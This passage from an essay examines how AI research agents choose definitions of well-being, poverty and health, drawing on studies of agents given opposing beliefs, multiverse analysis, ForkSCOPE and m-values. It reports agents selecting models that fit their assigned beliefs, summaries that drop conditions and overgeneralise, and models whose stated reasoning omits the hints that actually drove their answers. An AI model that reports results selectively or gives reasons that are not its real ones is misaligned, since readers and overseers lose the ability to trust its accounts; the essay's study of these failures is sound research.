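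Identifying a default definition therefore requires running the agent many times. An agent that picks life satisfaction 75 percent of the time would still pick it in all of ten runs about 6 percent of the time. The 50 Opus agents that chose variance ratios are better evidence of a default, because 50 identical choices would be very unlikely if Opus chose something else in more than about 6 percent of runs.

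### Immigration and support for social policy

The closest test in social science is *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), in which agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used an international survey that 73 human teams had analysed for the same purpose. Claude Code, on Opus 4.7, and Codex, on GPT-5.5, did the task 20 times each, choosing their own outcomes, measures, countries and methods.

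The survey covers attitudes to six policy areas: jobs, unemployment, income differences, old age, housing and health. An analyst can study the areas separately or choose which ones to combine into a single scale. That choice is close to a value judgment, since people who disagree about what a government owes its citizens may also disagree about what counts as social policy. The combined scale was the only outcome on which both agents' estimates differed clearly from those of the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues infer from the pattern of the estimates that this difference probably arose because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of items, while the human teams combined items in more varied ways and for theoretical reasons.

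The agents also differed on what "immigration" means. It can mean the number of immigrants already in a country (the stock) or the number arriving (the flow). Claude Code's main analyses put both into one model, estimating the effect of each with the other held constant. Codex used one at a time, as did all 20 human teams in the comparison.

Both agents chose a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10 percent of the Claude Code runs and 5 percent of the Codex runs. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as the published study behind the hypothesis, as did 30 percent of the Codex runs and 25 percent of the human teams. The literature may have influenced this choice, but Claude Code often chose countries by a written rule, which might produce much the same list without any copying. One such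 rule required a country to be a long-standing member of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), to be politically free and to have taken part in at least two rounds of the survey. Either way, findings about what "the public" thinks of welfare would mostly describe the public in rich, long-established democracies.

The agents still estimated more models than the human teams, with an average of 53 per run for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, compared with 16 for the human teams. Because an agent like this may try several definitions, its default is the one it uses in its main analysis. Telling the agents that they were against immigration changed some of their methods but not their average estimates.

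### What carries over to health, well-being and poverty

As of autumn 2026, no published study appears to have given agents data on health, well-being or poverty, left the definition open and recorded which one the agents used. This section therefore has to rely on evidence from finance and immigration, some of which transfers better than the rest.

A single choice of definition can reverse a result in health and social science just as it can in finance, because the effect is arithmetic. Measuring trading volume in shares instead of dollars reverses its trend, and ranking two towns by poverty gap instead of headcount reverses their order, whoever does the analysis. Model families probably differ in their default definitions outside finance too, since nothing about the difference seems specific to finance and the immigration study found a similar one between Claude Code and Codex. A health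 agency that changed its AI supplier could then see its obesity figures change because the new model used waist measurements where the old one had used BMI. But the finance results don't show which model would use which measure.

So far, the case that values affect these choices rests only on analogy. An agent can choose between autocorrelation and variance ratios without any view of what is good for people, so preferences from post-training had little opportunity to influence that choice. They might matter more when an agent chooses whether to measure well-being by a person's feelings or by her own judgment of her life. But they might matter no more than before if the agent treats this as another technical choice and follows custom.

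Two features of the finance experiment probably made the agents' choices more varied and more visible than they would be in ordinary use. The data consisted of raw trades and price quotes, so every agent had to construct its measures. Household surveys usually include a life-satisfaction score or a poverty indicator, and many agents may use it instead of constructing their own. The instructions also told each agent to propose a measure and explain why. An agent asked only "does unemployment lower well-being?" may not explain its choice of measure.

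A narrow range of defaults is also a more serious problem when the concept is thick. Finance loses a method if no agent estimates relative changes in a market. But if agents never measure poverty by what people lack, or measure well-being only by life satisfaction, their research will keep leaving out the views of people who reasonably define these concepts differently. That would be imposition in Alexandrova's sense, even if no developer or user intended it.

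A direct test would not cost much. Researchers could give agents the British survey that Hoang and Knabe used, ask whether unemployment lowers well-being, and record which of its well-being measures each agent used for its headline result. Testing three models on two versions of the file (each with a different measure ready to use) and two wordings of the question, with 50 runs of each combination, would take 600 runs. The total would be about $1,900 if each run cost $3.17, the median cost per agent in the first stage of Gao and Xiao's experiment.

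The researchers should also ask each model, in a separate conversation, what well-being is. A model might say that it includes relationships, meaning and daily feelings, yet use the life-satisfaction column in all 50 of its runs as an agent. If the agents switched to whichever column was more convenient, the default would come largely from the file. If each model kept to its own measure in both versions of the file and under both wordings, the default would more likely come from its training.

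## How a written finding can conceal its value judgments

Even someone who knew an agent's default definitions could read one of its reports without noticing which definition it had used. Most people read the summary at the top, and many hear only a retelling of it. Suppose an agent has studied a scheme that gave out places on a retraining course by lottery, and has written this abstract:

> We compared 1,200 unemployed people who won a place on a free retraining course with 1,200 who applied but did not get one. One year later, the retrained group scored 0.4 points higher on well-being (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). Free retraining improves well-being, and governments should consider expanding it.

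The comparison may be fair and the figures accurate, but the last sentence depends on a view of what well-being is, and the reader can't tell whose view it is or how it entered the finding.

### Four histories of one abstract

Perhaps the dataset fixed the definition, because the survey only asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. The agent then had no choice of measure, although it did choose to call the answers "well-being". If the column already had that label, the agent may have had no sign that anyone had made a judgment. A franker abstract would describe the question and mention what the survey left out:

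> One year later, the retrained group rated their life satisfaction 0.4 points higher. The survey did not measure how people felt from day to day, so we do not know whether that improved.

Or perhaps the survey covered both life satisfaction and daily feelings, and the agent explained in its methods section that it would use life satisfaction. It hid nothing from people who read that far. But Peters, who thinks conditional claims can prevent inattention, requires the definition to appear both at the outset and in the conclusions, and an abstract is where most people meet the conclusions. The last sentence should therefore carry the condition:

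> If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, free retraining improved it.

A worse possibility is that the agent chose the definition after seeing the results. It might have tried three measures, found a clear benefit on one of them, and called that one well-being. The repair is to report all three and say when the choice came:

> The retrained group was 0.4 points more satisfied with their lives. We found no clear difference in how much people enjoyed their days or how worthwhile they found their activities. We chose life satisfaction as our main measure after seeing these results.

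Statisticians usually object to this practice because it produces flukes. If retraining did nothing and the three measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent instead of 5. A second study would probably expose a fluke, but it wouldn't help if retraining really does raise life satisfaction without changing daily feelings. In that case every figure would be right, but the claim about "well-being" would still have had three chances to come out true.

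Finally, the reason an agent gives for its definition may not be the one that produced it. Suppose the abstract had said, "We measured life satisfaction because it respects people's own judgment of their lives." That is a respectable argument. But suppose the agent had used life satisfaction because the file contained a finished score, while a score for daily feelings would have taken an hour of work with the diaries. The accurate version is less dignified:

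> We measured life satisfaction because the file contained a ready-made score. One can also defend this choice by saying that it respects people's own judgment of their lives.

The argument about respect is no better or worse than before, and a reader can assess it without knowing what went on in the agent. But she gets the false impression that the agent weighed the alternatives and would have used another measure if the argument had failed.

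These histories are detected in different ways. A reader can find what the dataset left out by checking the questionnaire, and can find a definition missing from the headline in the methods section. To learn that the agent chose its definition after seeing the results, the reader needs a log of the analysis. A false reason is the hardest to detect, because the agent may also write it in the log. Detecting it usually requires running the agent again with something changed, such as a file with no ready-made score, to see whether the choice changes too.

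### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had both a complete log and a controlled change. They picked four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects BMI. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents, 160 agents in all. On immigration and coffee the two sides disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad, while on social media and gut bacteria one side believed in an effect and the other was sceptical.

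All the agents ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and agents working on the same question had the same data. Each agent was told to analyse the data rigorously but was not asked for a particular result. It fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see the results of earlier rounds. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results on all four questions. Their results moved further apart round by round as they tried different kinds of model, and further still at the end, because the model each agent picked fitted its belief better than its average tenth-round model did.

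On immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and stated their own views. Both estimated how much support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for the agents. The agents differed much more than the humans in how statistically strong their findings looked. Their gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

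Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents on the two sides still differed by 0.8 points.

The agents' beliefs affected their results partly through how they defined immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Both measures are defensible, so an agent could get closer to the answer it expected without doing anything that looked wrong.

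The experiment strongly encouraged agents to act on their beliefs. The immigration instructions stated a belief and told agents to approach the analysis "from this perspective" and to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible. Every round began with "Recall your perspective on this research question." The task also required each agent to try 100 models and report one, which is selective reporting by design. By contrast, in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment on the same survey, an anti-immigration belief did not change the agents' average estimates. The repeated reminders and the forced choice of one model may explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested this.

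### What "health" meant

Two of the four outcomes, health and mental health, are thick concepts. Of the other two, BMI is a plain measurement and support for welfare is only close to a thick concept. It would be useful to know whether the agents that favoured coffee defined health differently from the agents that opposed it.

Miao and colleagues report that pro-coffee agents found more favourable effects on health than anti-coffee agents, but they don't say what any of the agents counted as health. The data came from a large American health survey with dietary, clinical and laboratory measurements, so "health" could have meant blood pressure, blood sugar, or how healthy people said they felt. Miao and colleagues print the full instructions only for the immigration question and refer readers to an online repository for the others. They had little reason to include more, since they were studying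 how agents behave rather than what coffee does.

They also ran a version of the experiment, again only for immigration, that fixed both definitions. Every agent had to estimate the effect of the number of immigrants living in a country on a single combined score of support for welfare. The two sides still disagreed. So an agent's belief can affect its finding even when the definitions are settled in advance, because the agent can still choose which countries and years to include and what to adjust for. The article shows the remaining gap in a chart without stating its size, so it's unclear how much of the original gap came from the definitions. They probably contributed something, because the choice of welfare outcome and of immigration measure were among the best predictors of whether a model gave a positive or negative effect.

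### What reviewers could see

An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 137 of the agents' 160 findings. Miao and colleagues also asked people with PhD-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the findings. Three people judged each finding, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. In the AI review, the pass rates for opposite beliefs did not differ significantly on any question.

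These figures don't show that experts looked for a hidden value judgment and missed it. Another agent had already checked the analyses and repaired their statistical inference where necessary. The reviewers then read a summary of the one model the agent had picked, which didn't mention the other 99. Under their instructions, a different defensible measure "is a different reasonable analysis, not a mistake", so a reviewer who followed them could not have failed a finding for using a convenient definition of health. Journal referees are in much the same position, so this is a fair imitation of ordinary peer review.

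The figures also don't show that the AI reviewer could tell sound analyses from unsound ones. It agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40, or 70 percent. Two reviewers who passed findings at random, one passing 86 percent and the other 78 percent, would agree about as often. The human reviewers didn't agree very closely with one another. The review does show that opposite answers to the same question can both look acceptable to people who see only the final analysis.

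AI agents already carry out whole policy evaluations, and Gao and Xiao cite the Social Catalyst Lab as an example, so it matters how an agent describes the outcome in its account of a policy question. Miao and colleagues print two of the summaries that their reviewers read, both from the immigration question. In one, support for welfare means agreement that the government should provide a job for everyone who wants one, while in the other it means the average answer across all six of the survey's policy areas.

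A careful reader can see from either summary exactly how the outcome was defined, but neither summary gives a reason for the definition. Someone who thinks of welfare as help for people who can't work would reject the jobs item as a measure of support for welfare. In the six-item average, a jobs guarantee counts for as much as health care for the sick, and a reader would have to notice the word "unweighted" to realise that this was a choice. The agents had recorded a rationale for each model in their logs, but the summary format had no place for one.

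### Summaries that drop the condition

Suppose an agent does everything right and writes that retraining improved well-being among the people in the study, if well-being is satisfaction with one's life. Somebody will then ask a language model to summarise the report.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they came from. They counted a conclusion as general if it did any of the following:

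- It made an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense, where "improved" would describe the people studied and "improves" describes people at large.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a general conclusion. The table shows what percentage of the model's summaries of those abstracts contained one, after a plain request and after a request with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

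| Model | Plain request (%) | Request for accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made general conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with both requests, it nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. They also compared models with human experts who had summarised 100 medical articles for a digest read by doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

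The test is strict, since a change of tense alone was enough, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were true. Some surely were, but a few of their examples show how much a summary can omit. One article found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, "without an effect on BMI". In LLaMA's summary, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control. The summary omitted the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on BMI. The last omission matters to a reader who thinks that treating diabetes well includes reducing weight. "Safe" is also partly evaluative, because calling a drug safe means judging that its risks are acceptable.

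This kind of shortening can also remove the condition from a conditional claim, since the condition is a qualifier like the others. "If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, retraining improved it among the people we studied" becomes "retraining improves well-being". The shorter version changes the past tense to the present, generalizes from the people studied to people in general, and drops the "if". Peters and Chin-Yee measured the loss of tense and quantity but did not examine conditions about definitions, so their results are only indirect evidence here. Still, models that drop "over 26 weeks" probably don't reliably keep "if well-being is life satisfaction", which sounds more pedantic.

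The loss also accumulates with each retelling. If each one keeps the condition 80 percent of the time, and none restores it, about half of the accounts still have it after three retellings (0.8³ = 0.51). A paper can easily go through an abstract, a model's summary and a news story before it reaches a minister.

Cautious wording doesn't replace stating the condition a claim depends on, such as that "well-being" means life satisfaction. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often kept words such as "suggests" or "may", which express doubt about the evidence. From "Retraining may improve well-being", a reader learns that the researchers could be wrong about the effect, but not that they mean life satisfaction, and further evidence for the effect wouldn't tell her. Such wording may also be getting rarer. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in abstracts on machine learning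 and language processing fell by 22.8 percent after language models came into use, though this is only a correlation, in fields that rarely study thick concepts.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general sentences, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", differently. A scientist who writes such a sentence for colleagues may expect them to infer the limits it leaves out, but a layperson or a model may not infer them.

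The models in the 2025 comparison are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Related evidence suggests that the problem persists. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, put 40 research questions from newly accepted papers to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When asked whether earlier work had studied them, the model correctly classed 98 percent as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8 percent of the time, and it overstated what related papers had established. All six frontier systems in the study had a similar gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points, and more capable models tended to have larger ones.

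### Whether stated reasons name the real ones

An agent's written reasoning might reveal what a summary leaves out, but general research gives reason to doubt that it reliably does. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then often chose "A" when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about a quarter of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about two-fifths. Both experiments used quiz questions and models that developers have since replaced, so the rates may be quite different for an agent analysing a survey today.

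In an example from Miao and colleagues, two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple model and got nearly the same result, a small negative effect of immigration on support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded the effect as "consistently negative". The pro-immigration agent wrote that the model "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and proposed comparing each country only with itself over time.

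The second agent gave a good reason, one that many economists would have given. But the agents had the same data and had been given different beliefs, so the belief is a likely cause of their different reactions, and neither agent mentioned it. The two quotations are weak evidence, though, because the researchers picked them as illustrations. The proposed change also wasn't convenient for the agent, since comparing countries only with themselves made a positive effect somewhat less likely on average. The agent may have objected to avoid a result that conflicted with its belief, or it may have been doing its job well. Telling which would require counting how often agents with each belief raised the objection, and whether they raised it equally often against results that supported their belief.

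That sort of count would be fairly easy for a choice of definition. Researchers could test agents on two versions of a survey file, each with a different measure of well-being ready to use, and also collect the agents' reasons for their choice. If the agents praised people's own judgment of their lives when life satisfaction was ready to use, and the importance of lived experience when daily feelings were, their reasons would depend on which measure the file supplied.

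### Habit and intent

An author may conceal a value judgment out of habit, by writing the way her field usually writes without thinking about the definition, or on purpose, by picking or wording the finding so that readers won't notice the judgment. Both can produce the same abstract, but they need different remedies. A reminder or a required sentence in the abstract may be enough for an author who only forgot.

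Most of the evidence on AI suggests that models conceal value judgments out of habit rather than intent. GPT-6 Astra could recognise that questions were open but failed to say so. When Zyskind built a fixed answer from the model's separate judgments, the share of answers that said so plainly rose from 8 to 95 percent. A model trying to mislead would presumably have distorted the separate judgments too. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, since the people who rate models' answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones to careful ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

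The agents with opposing beliefs are a harder case. They chose results that suited their beliefs, which goes beyond careless wording. But people who sincerely trust the findings they expected do this too, and the agents kept the required record of all 100 models, so this looks more like bias than deceit. It also isn't evidence that an AI model has political aims of its own, because the researchers supplied the beliefs.

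Where the evidence shows something like intent, it comes from a person. Bertran and colleagues got more supportive findings from agents whose instructions encouraged them to look for support. Miao and colleagues report that explicit prompting can get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary framing shifted results only modestly in earlier studies. A user can also get a misleading result from honest agents. An analysis in their experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a ministry could buy 20 for about $34 and publish the one that makes its retraining scheme look best. Each of the 20 reports might accurately describe the definition of well-being it used, and the agent that wrote the published one would have had no information about the other 19.

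Human authors do all of this as well. The human teams' findings on immigration differed by belief even more than the agents' did, but the teams may also have differed in training or experience, whereas the agents on the two sides were copies of the same model. Gao and Xiao had agents re-examine ten published studies by human researchers in information systems, finance and economics. The published articles mostly didn't mention the choices that could do most to overturn their conclusions. In five of the ten, the authors had assured readers that a result was robust, but their own data did not support this. Most of the decisive choices were technical, such as how to calculate standard errors, so this is evidence that authors leave out important choices in general, not that they hide value judgments in particular.

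How often human researchers state general conclusions also depends on where they publish. Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 abstracts from medical journals and 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. General conclusions appeared in 20 of the medical abstracts and 88 of the others. Leading medical journals commonly prefer authors to report results in the past tense, and authors who want to publish there comply. This probably explains the gap better than a difference in how modest the researchers are by nature.

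## Ways to expose and settle the value judgments

If a journal's preference for the past tense can change how authors write up their results, a rule about value judgments might get them to mention those too. Alexandrova proposes three rules for researchers who make mixed claims:

1. Find and state the value judgments that the methods and measures presuppose.
2. Check whether the finding holds on every side of the disagreement about values.
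3. If it doesn't, let the people concerned help to choose the measure.

The first rule guards against inattention, and the other two guard against imposition. An AI analyst can do much of the stating and checking by itself, and more cheaply than a person, but consulting the people concerned can't be automated in the same way.

### Stating the value judgment

Alexandrova thinks that one sentence in the methods section is sometimes enough, such as "this study assumes well-being to be a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions". She also wants researchers to acknowledge that other views exist and that the disagreement is partly about values, not just about which measure is more convenient. An agent could write "we took well-being to be satisfaction with one's life, and people who think it lies in how one feels from day to day would reject this measure". This is better than "we used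 life satisfaction, a standard measure of well-being", which neither states the assumption about what well-being is nor acknowledges other views.

This is harder when nobody has said what a measure is supposed to capture. One research tradition measures child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. No researcher claims that these statistics constitute child well-being, and most never define it. Alexandrova considers this a failure to attend to one's values. An agent that received the index as a finished column could list every statistic in it and still be unable to state a definition. It should then report that the definition is missing and at least outline what it takes child well-being to be.

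Code can also contain a value judgment, as when an agent adjusts for household income. A checklist of common decisions might help the agent notice it, but *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) found that fixed checklists miss many decisions. The study looked at 207 of the analyses of football red cards run by Bertran and colleagues' agents. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in these analyses using a list of 21 types, but a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of them.

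ForkSCOPE, the tool that Balaji and colleagues built, has no list in advance. A language model builds one from the analyses:

1. It divides each script into lines that make a decision and lines that don't, such as those that load a file or draw a chart. It then matches each decision to whatever the written report says about it.
2. It treats two decisions as the same option if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did.
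3. It groups options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in one script. If not, they are rival answers to the same question.

A person reviews the doubtful cases and can trace every fork back to the lines of code behind it. ForkSCOPE produced 317 forks, most of them rare, from 204 usable agent analyses and 19 by human teams. Balaji and colleagues compared the most common forks with a list of eleven decision points that Bertran and colleagues had compiled. ForkSCOPE had found at least 91 percent of the eleven. But 60 percent of the most common forks were missing from the list, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached.

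The written reports also left out some decisions. Someone who read only the prose would have found about 64 percent of the agents' decisions and 53 percent of the human teams'. Even when the code was available for comparison, 7 to 9 percent of the decisions had no matching statement in the report. That figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading, and nobody has established which model was right.

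This was one case study of analytic choices in general, and red cards are not a thick concept. Still, a disclosure form with blanks for "poverty line" and "weights" would probably miss judgments its designers hadn't thought of, such as how much less a child needs than an adult.

ForkSCOPE could miss a choice of definition in several ways. It finds a fork only where analyses differ, so if every agent counted people living on less than $3.00 a day as poor, the poverty line would not appear as a choice. If the data came with a column headed "poor", the tool might classify the line of code that reads it as loading a file and miss the definition. And if a careful agent reported both life satisfaction and daily feelings in one script, the tool might treat them as answers to separate questions instead of rival definitions of well-being. Someone would still have to check which one the headline calls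 "well-being".

### Checking whether the finding holds

Some findings hold on any plausible definition. Alexandrova hopes the same is true of good measures of child well-being, since children who grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people are doing well on all the major theories. If a finding is this robust, she thinks researchers need not settle which definition is right, though they should still say which account of well-being each measure presupposes.

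An agent could check this by running every definition it can think of, but it would be grading its own list. Gao and Xiao divided the work among several agents in a method they call agentic multiverse analysis. It starts from a published paper's data and code. An agent first reproduces the paper's main result, and nothing else happens until it succeeds. The process then has four main steps:

1. *List the forks.* One agent reads the paper, data and code and lists the choices the authors could have made differently. It produced between 138 and 266 options per paper.
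2. *Judge their validity.* Another agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It asks whether the option has a theoretical justification, is statistically sound and differs from the other options. It also picks the test of statistical significance before anyone has seen a result.
3. *Run the grid.* An implementation agent writes a script that runs the combinations, usually 100 to 250 of them. The grid varies only the four to eight decisions that seem most consequential and fixes the rest at a default.
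4. *Cross-examine.* A reviewing agent checks the script against the list and the data, and can halt the process until someone fixes an error. Other agents then compare the decisive forks with what the paper said about them and write the report.

Gao and Xiao used this method to re-examine the ten published studies, all from one management journal, at a cost of $28 to $96 per study. The reviewing agents caught five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy. The ten grids contained 1,755 estimates in total. For each paper, Gao and Xiao calculated what share of the alternative estimates were in the same direction as the published result, and what share were also statistically significant.

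In nine of the ten papers, most alternative analyses gave a result in the same direction as the published one (counting the stronger result where a paper had two). But only two papers had a result that stayed significant in more than half of the alternatives, and two had no result that stayed significant in any. Most of the decisive choices were technical, but one paper's conclusion also depended on how its authors defined the outcome. The conclusion held in 58 percent of the analyses that used their definition but in only 2 percent of those that used an alternative, although they had told readers that this choice made little difference.

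A low percentage of supporting analyses may only mean that the study had too little data, and a high one doesn't prove the result. In one paper, 47 percent of the alternative analyses supported the conclusion, but nearly all of those also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. They call it the m-value, for "multiverse". A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data, while an m-value holds the data fixed and imagines other analyses. Let *t* be the reported result and *T* the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors. Then

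*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

The m-value is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If authors picked their analyses at random, 5 percent of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

Researchers rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped. Miao and colleagues therefore use AI agents to generate a substitute for that record, in a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. They add agents with no stated belief to the agents with opposing beliefs from their experiment, pool every model the agents fit, and keep those that pass the AI review. For the question about immigration and support for welfare, 60 runs cost about $100 and produced over 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review.

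One human team's estimate on that question was strongly negative, with an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 1.5 percent of the agents' analyses (roughly 66 of 4,392) were at least as negative. Of 897 analyses by human teams that favoured or opposed immigration, 13.5 percent had m-values below 0.05. Miao and colleagues think that selective reporting may explain the excess over 5 percent. But about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents' range was narrow. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison with OpenAI's Codex, 93 percent of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold matched the original ones. This agreement is reassuring unless both sets of agents left out the same methods.

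An m-value also depends on how popular a definition is among the agents. If agents run 1,000 analyses of whether the north or the south of a country is poorer, 980 might use the headcount and find the north poorer, while the other 20 use the poverty gap and find the south poorer. A study that uses the poverty gap and reports that the south is poorer would then have an m-value of at most 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. Its result looks suspiciously extreme, even though the poverty gap may be the better measure. A low m-value is a good reason to ask authors why they chose their definition, but not enough reason to reject the definition.

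### Deciding which definitions are valid

Someone has to decide which definitions go into the comparison. Suppose an agent wants to know whether poverty has fallen in a country and tries six definitions: four fixed lines, an index of deprivations, and a relative line. Poverty falls on the first five and rises on the relative line. The validating agent then rules the relative line invalid on the grounds that it measures inequality, which some economists believe. The first agent can now report that poverty fell on every valid definition. Each calculation is correct, but the results leave out the relative idea of poverty that Eurostat uses.

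Gao and Xiao's validating agent checks whether an option is "theoretically justified". For a thick concept, the theory includes a view about what people need or what is good for them, so the agent would be making a value judgment. Different models may judge differently. Gao and Xiao had another company's model repeat the whole process. The two models' grades matched on 74 percent of the options about estimation, but on only 60 percent of those about what to measure and on whom. The models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Gao and Xiao did not test thick concepts, but there is little reason to expect closer agreement where the options reflect different values.

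Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of forks from several models. This should reduce omissions, though it won't help if all the models leave out the same definition. Their system also records why it excluded an option. For thick concepts, the report should publish that record and still give the result for any definition the agent excluded because of an assumption about what counts as poverty or health. It can leave out definitions excluded for an error, such as counting some households twice.

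Even a complete list doesn't show which definition is right, and Gao and Xiao say that their method can't establish whether a measure captures what it is meant to. If poverty fell on five definitions but rose on a sixth, which defines being poor as being unable to take part in one's society, the majority doesn't settle whether poverty fell. Someone who accepts the sixth definition has learned that poverty rose.

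### Consulting the people concerned

Between 2010 and 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public how it should measure the nation's well-being. Alexandrova recounts that the office published a list of proposed areas to measure and asked whether the list was complete, whether each area had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. People answered an online questionnaire, which the office advertised on its website, by letter and at public events. The resulting measure includes happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with objective indicators such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

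Alexandrova thinks the measure has problems but that its value judgments have arguably passed the kind of public test she has in mind. The office settled disputes between experts partly by including as many items as it practically could. This avoids excluding anyone's view, but it puts off deciding how much each item should count. If people become more satisfied but die younger, an agent asked whether well-being has risen still has to decide how to weigh the two changes. People also choose whether to fill in an online questionnaire, so those who do may not resemble the people a policy will affect.

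Alexandrova's own proposal is more demanding. It adapts deliberative polling, in which experts brief a representative group of citizens on a public question, and the citizens then discuss it with a trained moderator. Her group would include scholars of well-being, the researchers who measure it, the officials who use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. They would hear the advantages of each definition and try to agree on one, using voting rules they set themselves. She includes scientists for what they know about values, and everyone else because people in power can use measurements of well-being to dominate those they measure. She concedes that these exercises are expensive, hard to organise and might not succeed, but thinks that "it seems wrong not to try".

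In 2022 Alexandrova and Mark Fabian developed this into a case for "co-production", in which researchers define a measure with the people they study. They worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, on a definition of thriving. Manders (2024) summarises their argument in a master's thesis, *Limits to co-production in philosophy of measurement*. Researchers can treat a thick concept as a technical term and ignore its evaluative side, make the value judgment themselves and defend it, or share the decision equally with the people who provide and use the relevant services. Alexandrova and Fabian think sharing the decision makes the choice politically legitimate.

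Manders agrees that technical definitions still involve value judgments. On one definition, a patient with diabetes is "empowered" if she understands the disease and can make the right choices about her care. Somebody has to decide which choices are right, and a patient whose memory is failing may be unable to meet the standard whatever help she gets. An AI analyst that accepts a column headed "empowerment" without comment also treats the concept as a technical term.

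But Manders also objects to co-production for chronically ill patients. She argues that doctors and patients can't have equal power, and that a definition produced this way has a limited scope. She also thinks it unjustifiable to make patients responsible for defining a complex concept when the social consequences are so hard to foresee. The objection about power is serious, because a patient may hesitate to contradict the doctor who treats her. Independent moderators and secret ballots would help, but probably wouldn't solve the problem completely. The objection about responsibility is weaker, because researchers who share a decision are still responsible for their part in it, and patients live with the consequences of a definition whether or not they helped to write it.

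For AI, the most important questions about panels are how much they cost and how widely their definitions apply. An agent can analyse a survey for a few dollars, so nobody will convene a panel for each analysis, but many analyses could share one. If a panel on poverty cost $200,000 and agents used its definition 10,000 times, it would add $20 to each analysis. But a definition has less authority in places and times further from those of the people who agreed to it. A panel in Glasgow can't settle what poverty means in Lusaka. An agent that uses a panel's definition should therefore report whom the panel represented and when it met.

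AI might also make the discussion itself easier. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that people discussing political questions in small groups preferred summary statements drafted by a language model to those written by human mediators. It is unclear whether anyone has used such a system to choose a measure of health, well-being or poverty. ForkSCOPE, agentic multiverse analysis and Agentic Bootstrap don't involve consulting the people a measure affects. Asking agents to play poor people would not be consultation either, though it would be easier. Agreement among the agents would also mean little, since Gao and Xiao's agents converged largely by copying one another.

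### A disclosure statement for a poverty finding

Suppose a user gives an agent the World Bank's counts of people below several fixed poverty lines and asks whether world poverty has fallen since 1990, without defining poverty. The agent's report could open with the statement below. The poverty figures are the Bank's, but the details about the agent are invented. The statement puts the opposing results side by side, each with its condition, so that a summary is less likely to keep only one. It also reports what happened when somebody changed the file, because an agent's stated reason for a choice may not be the real one.

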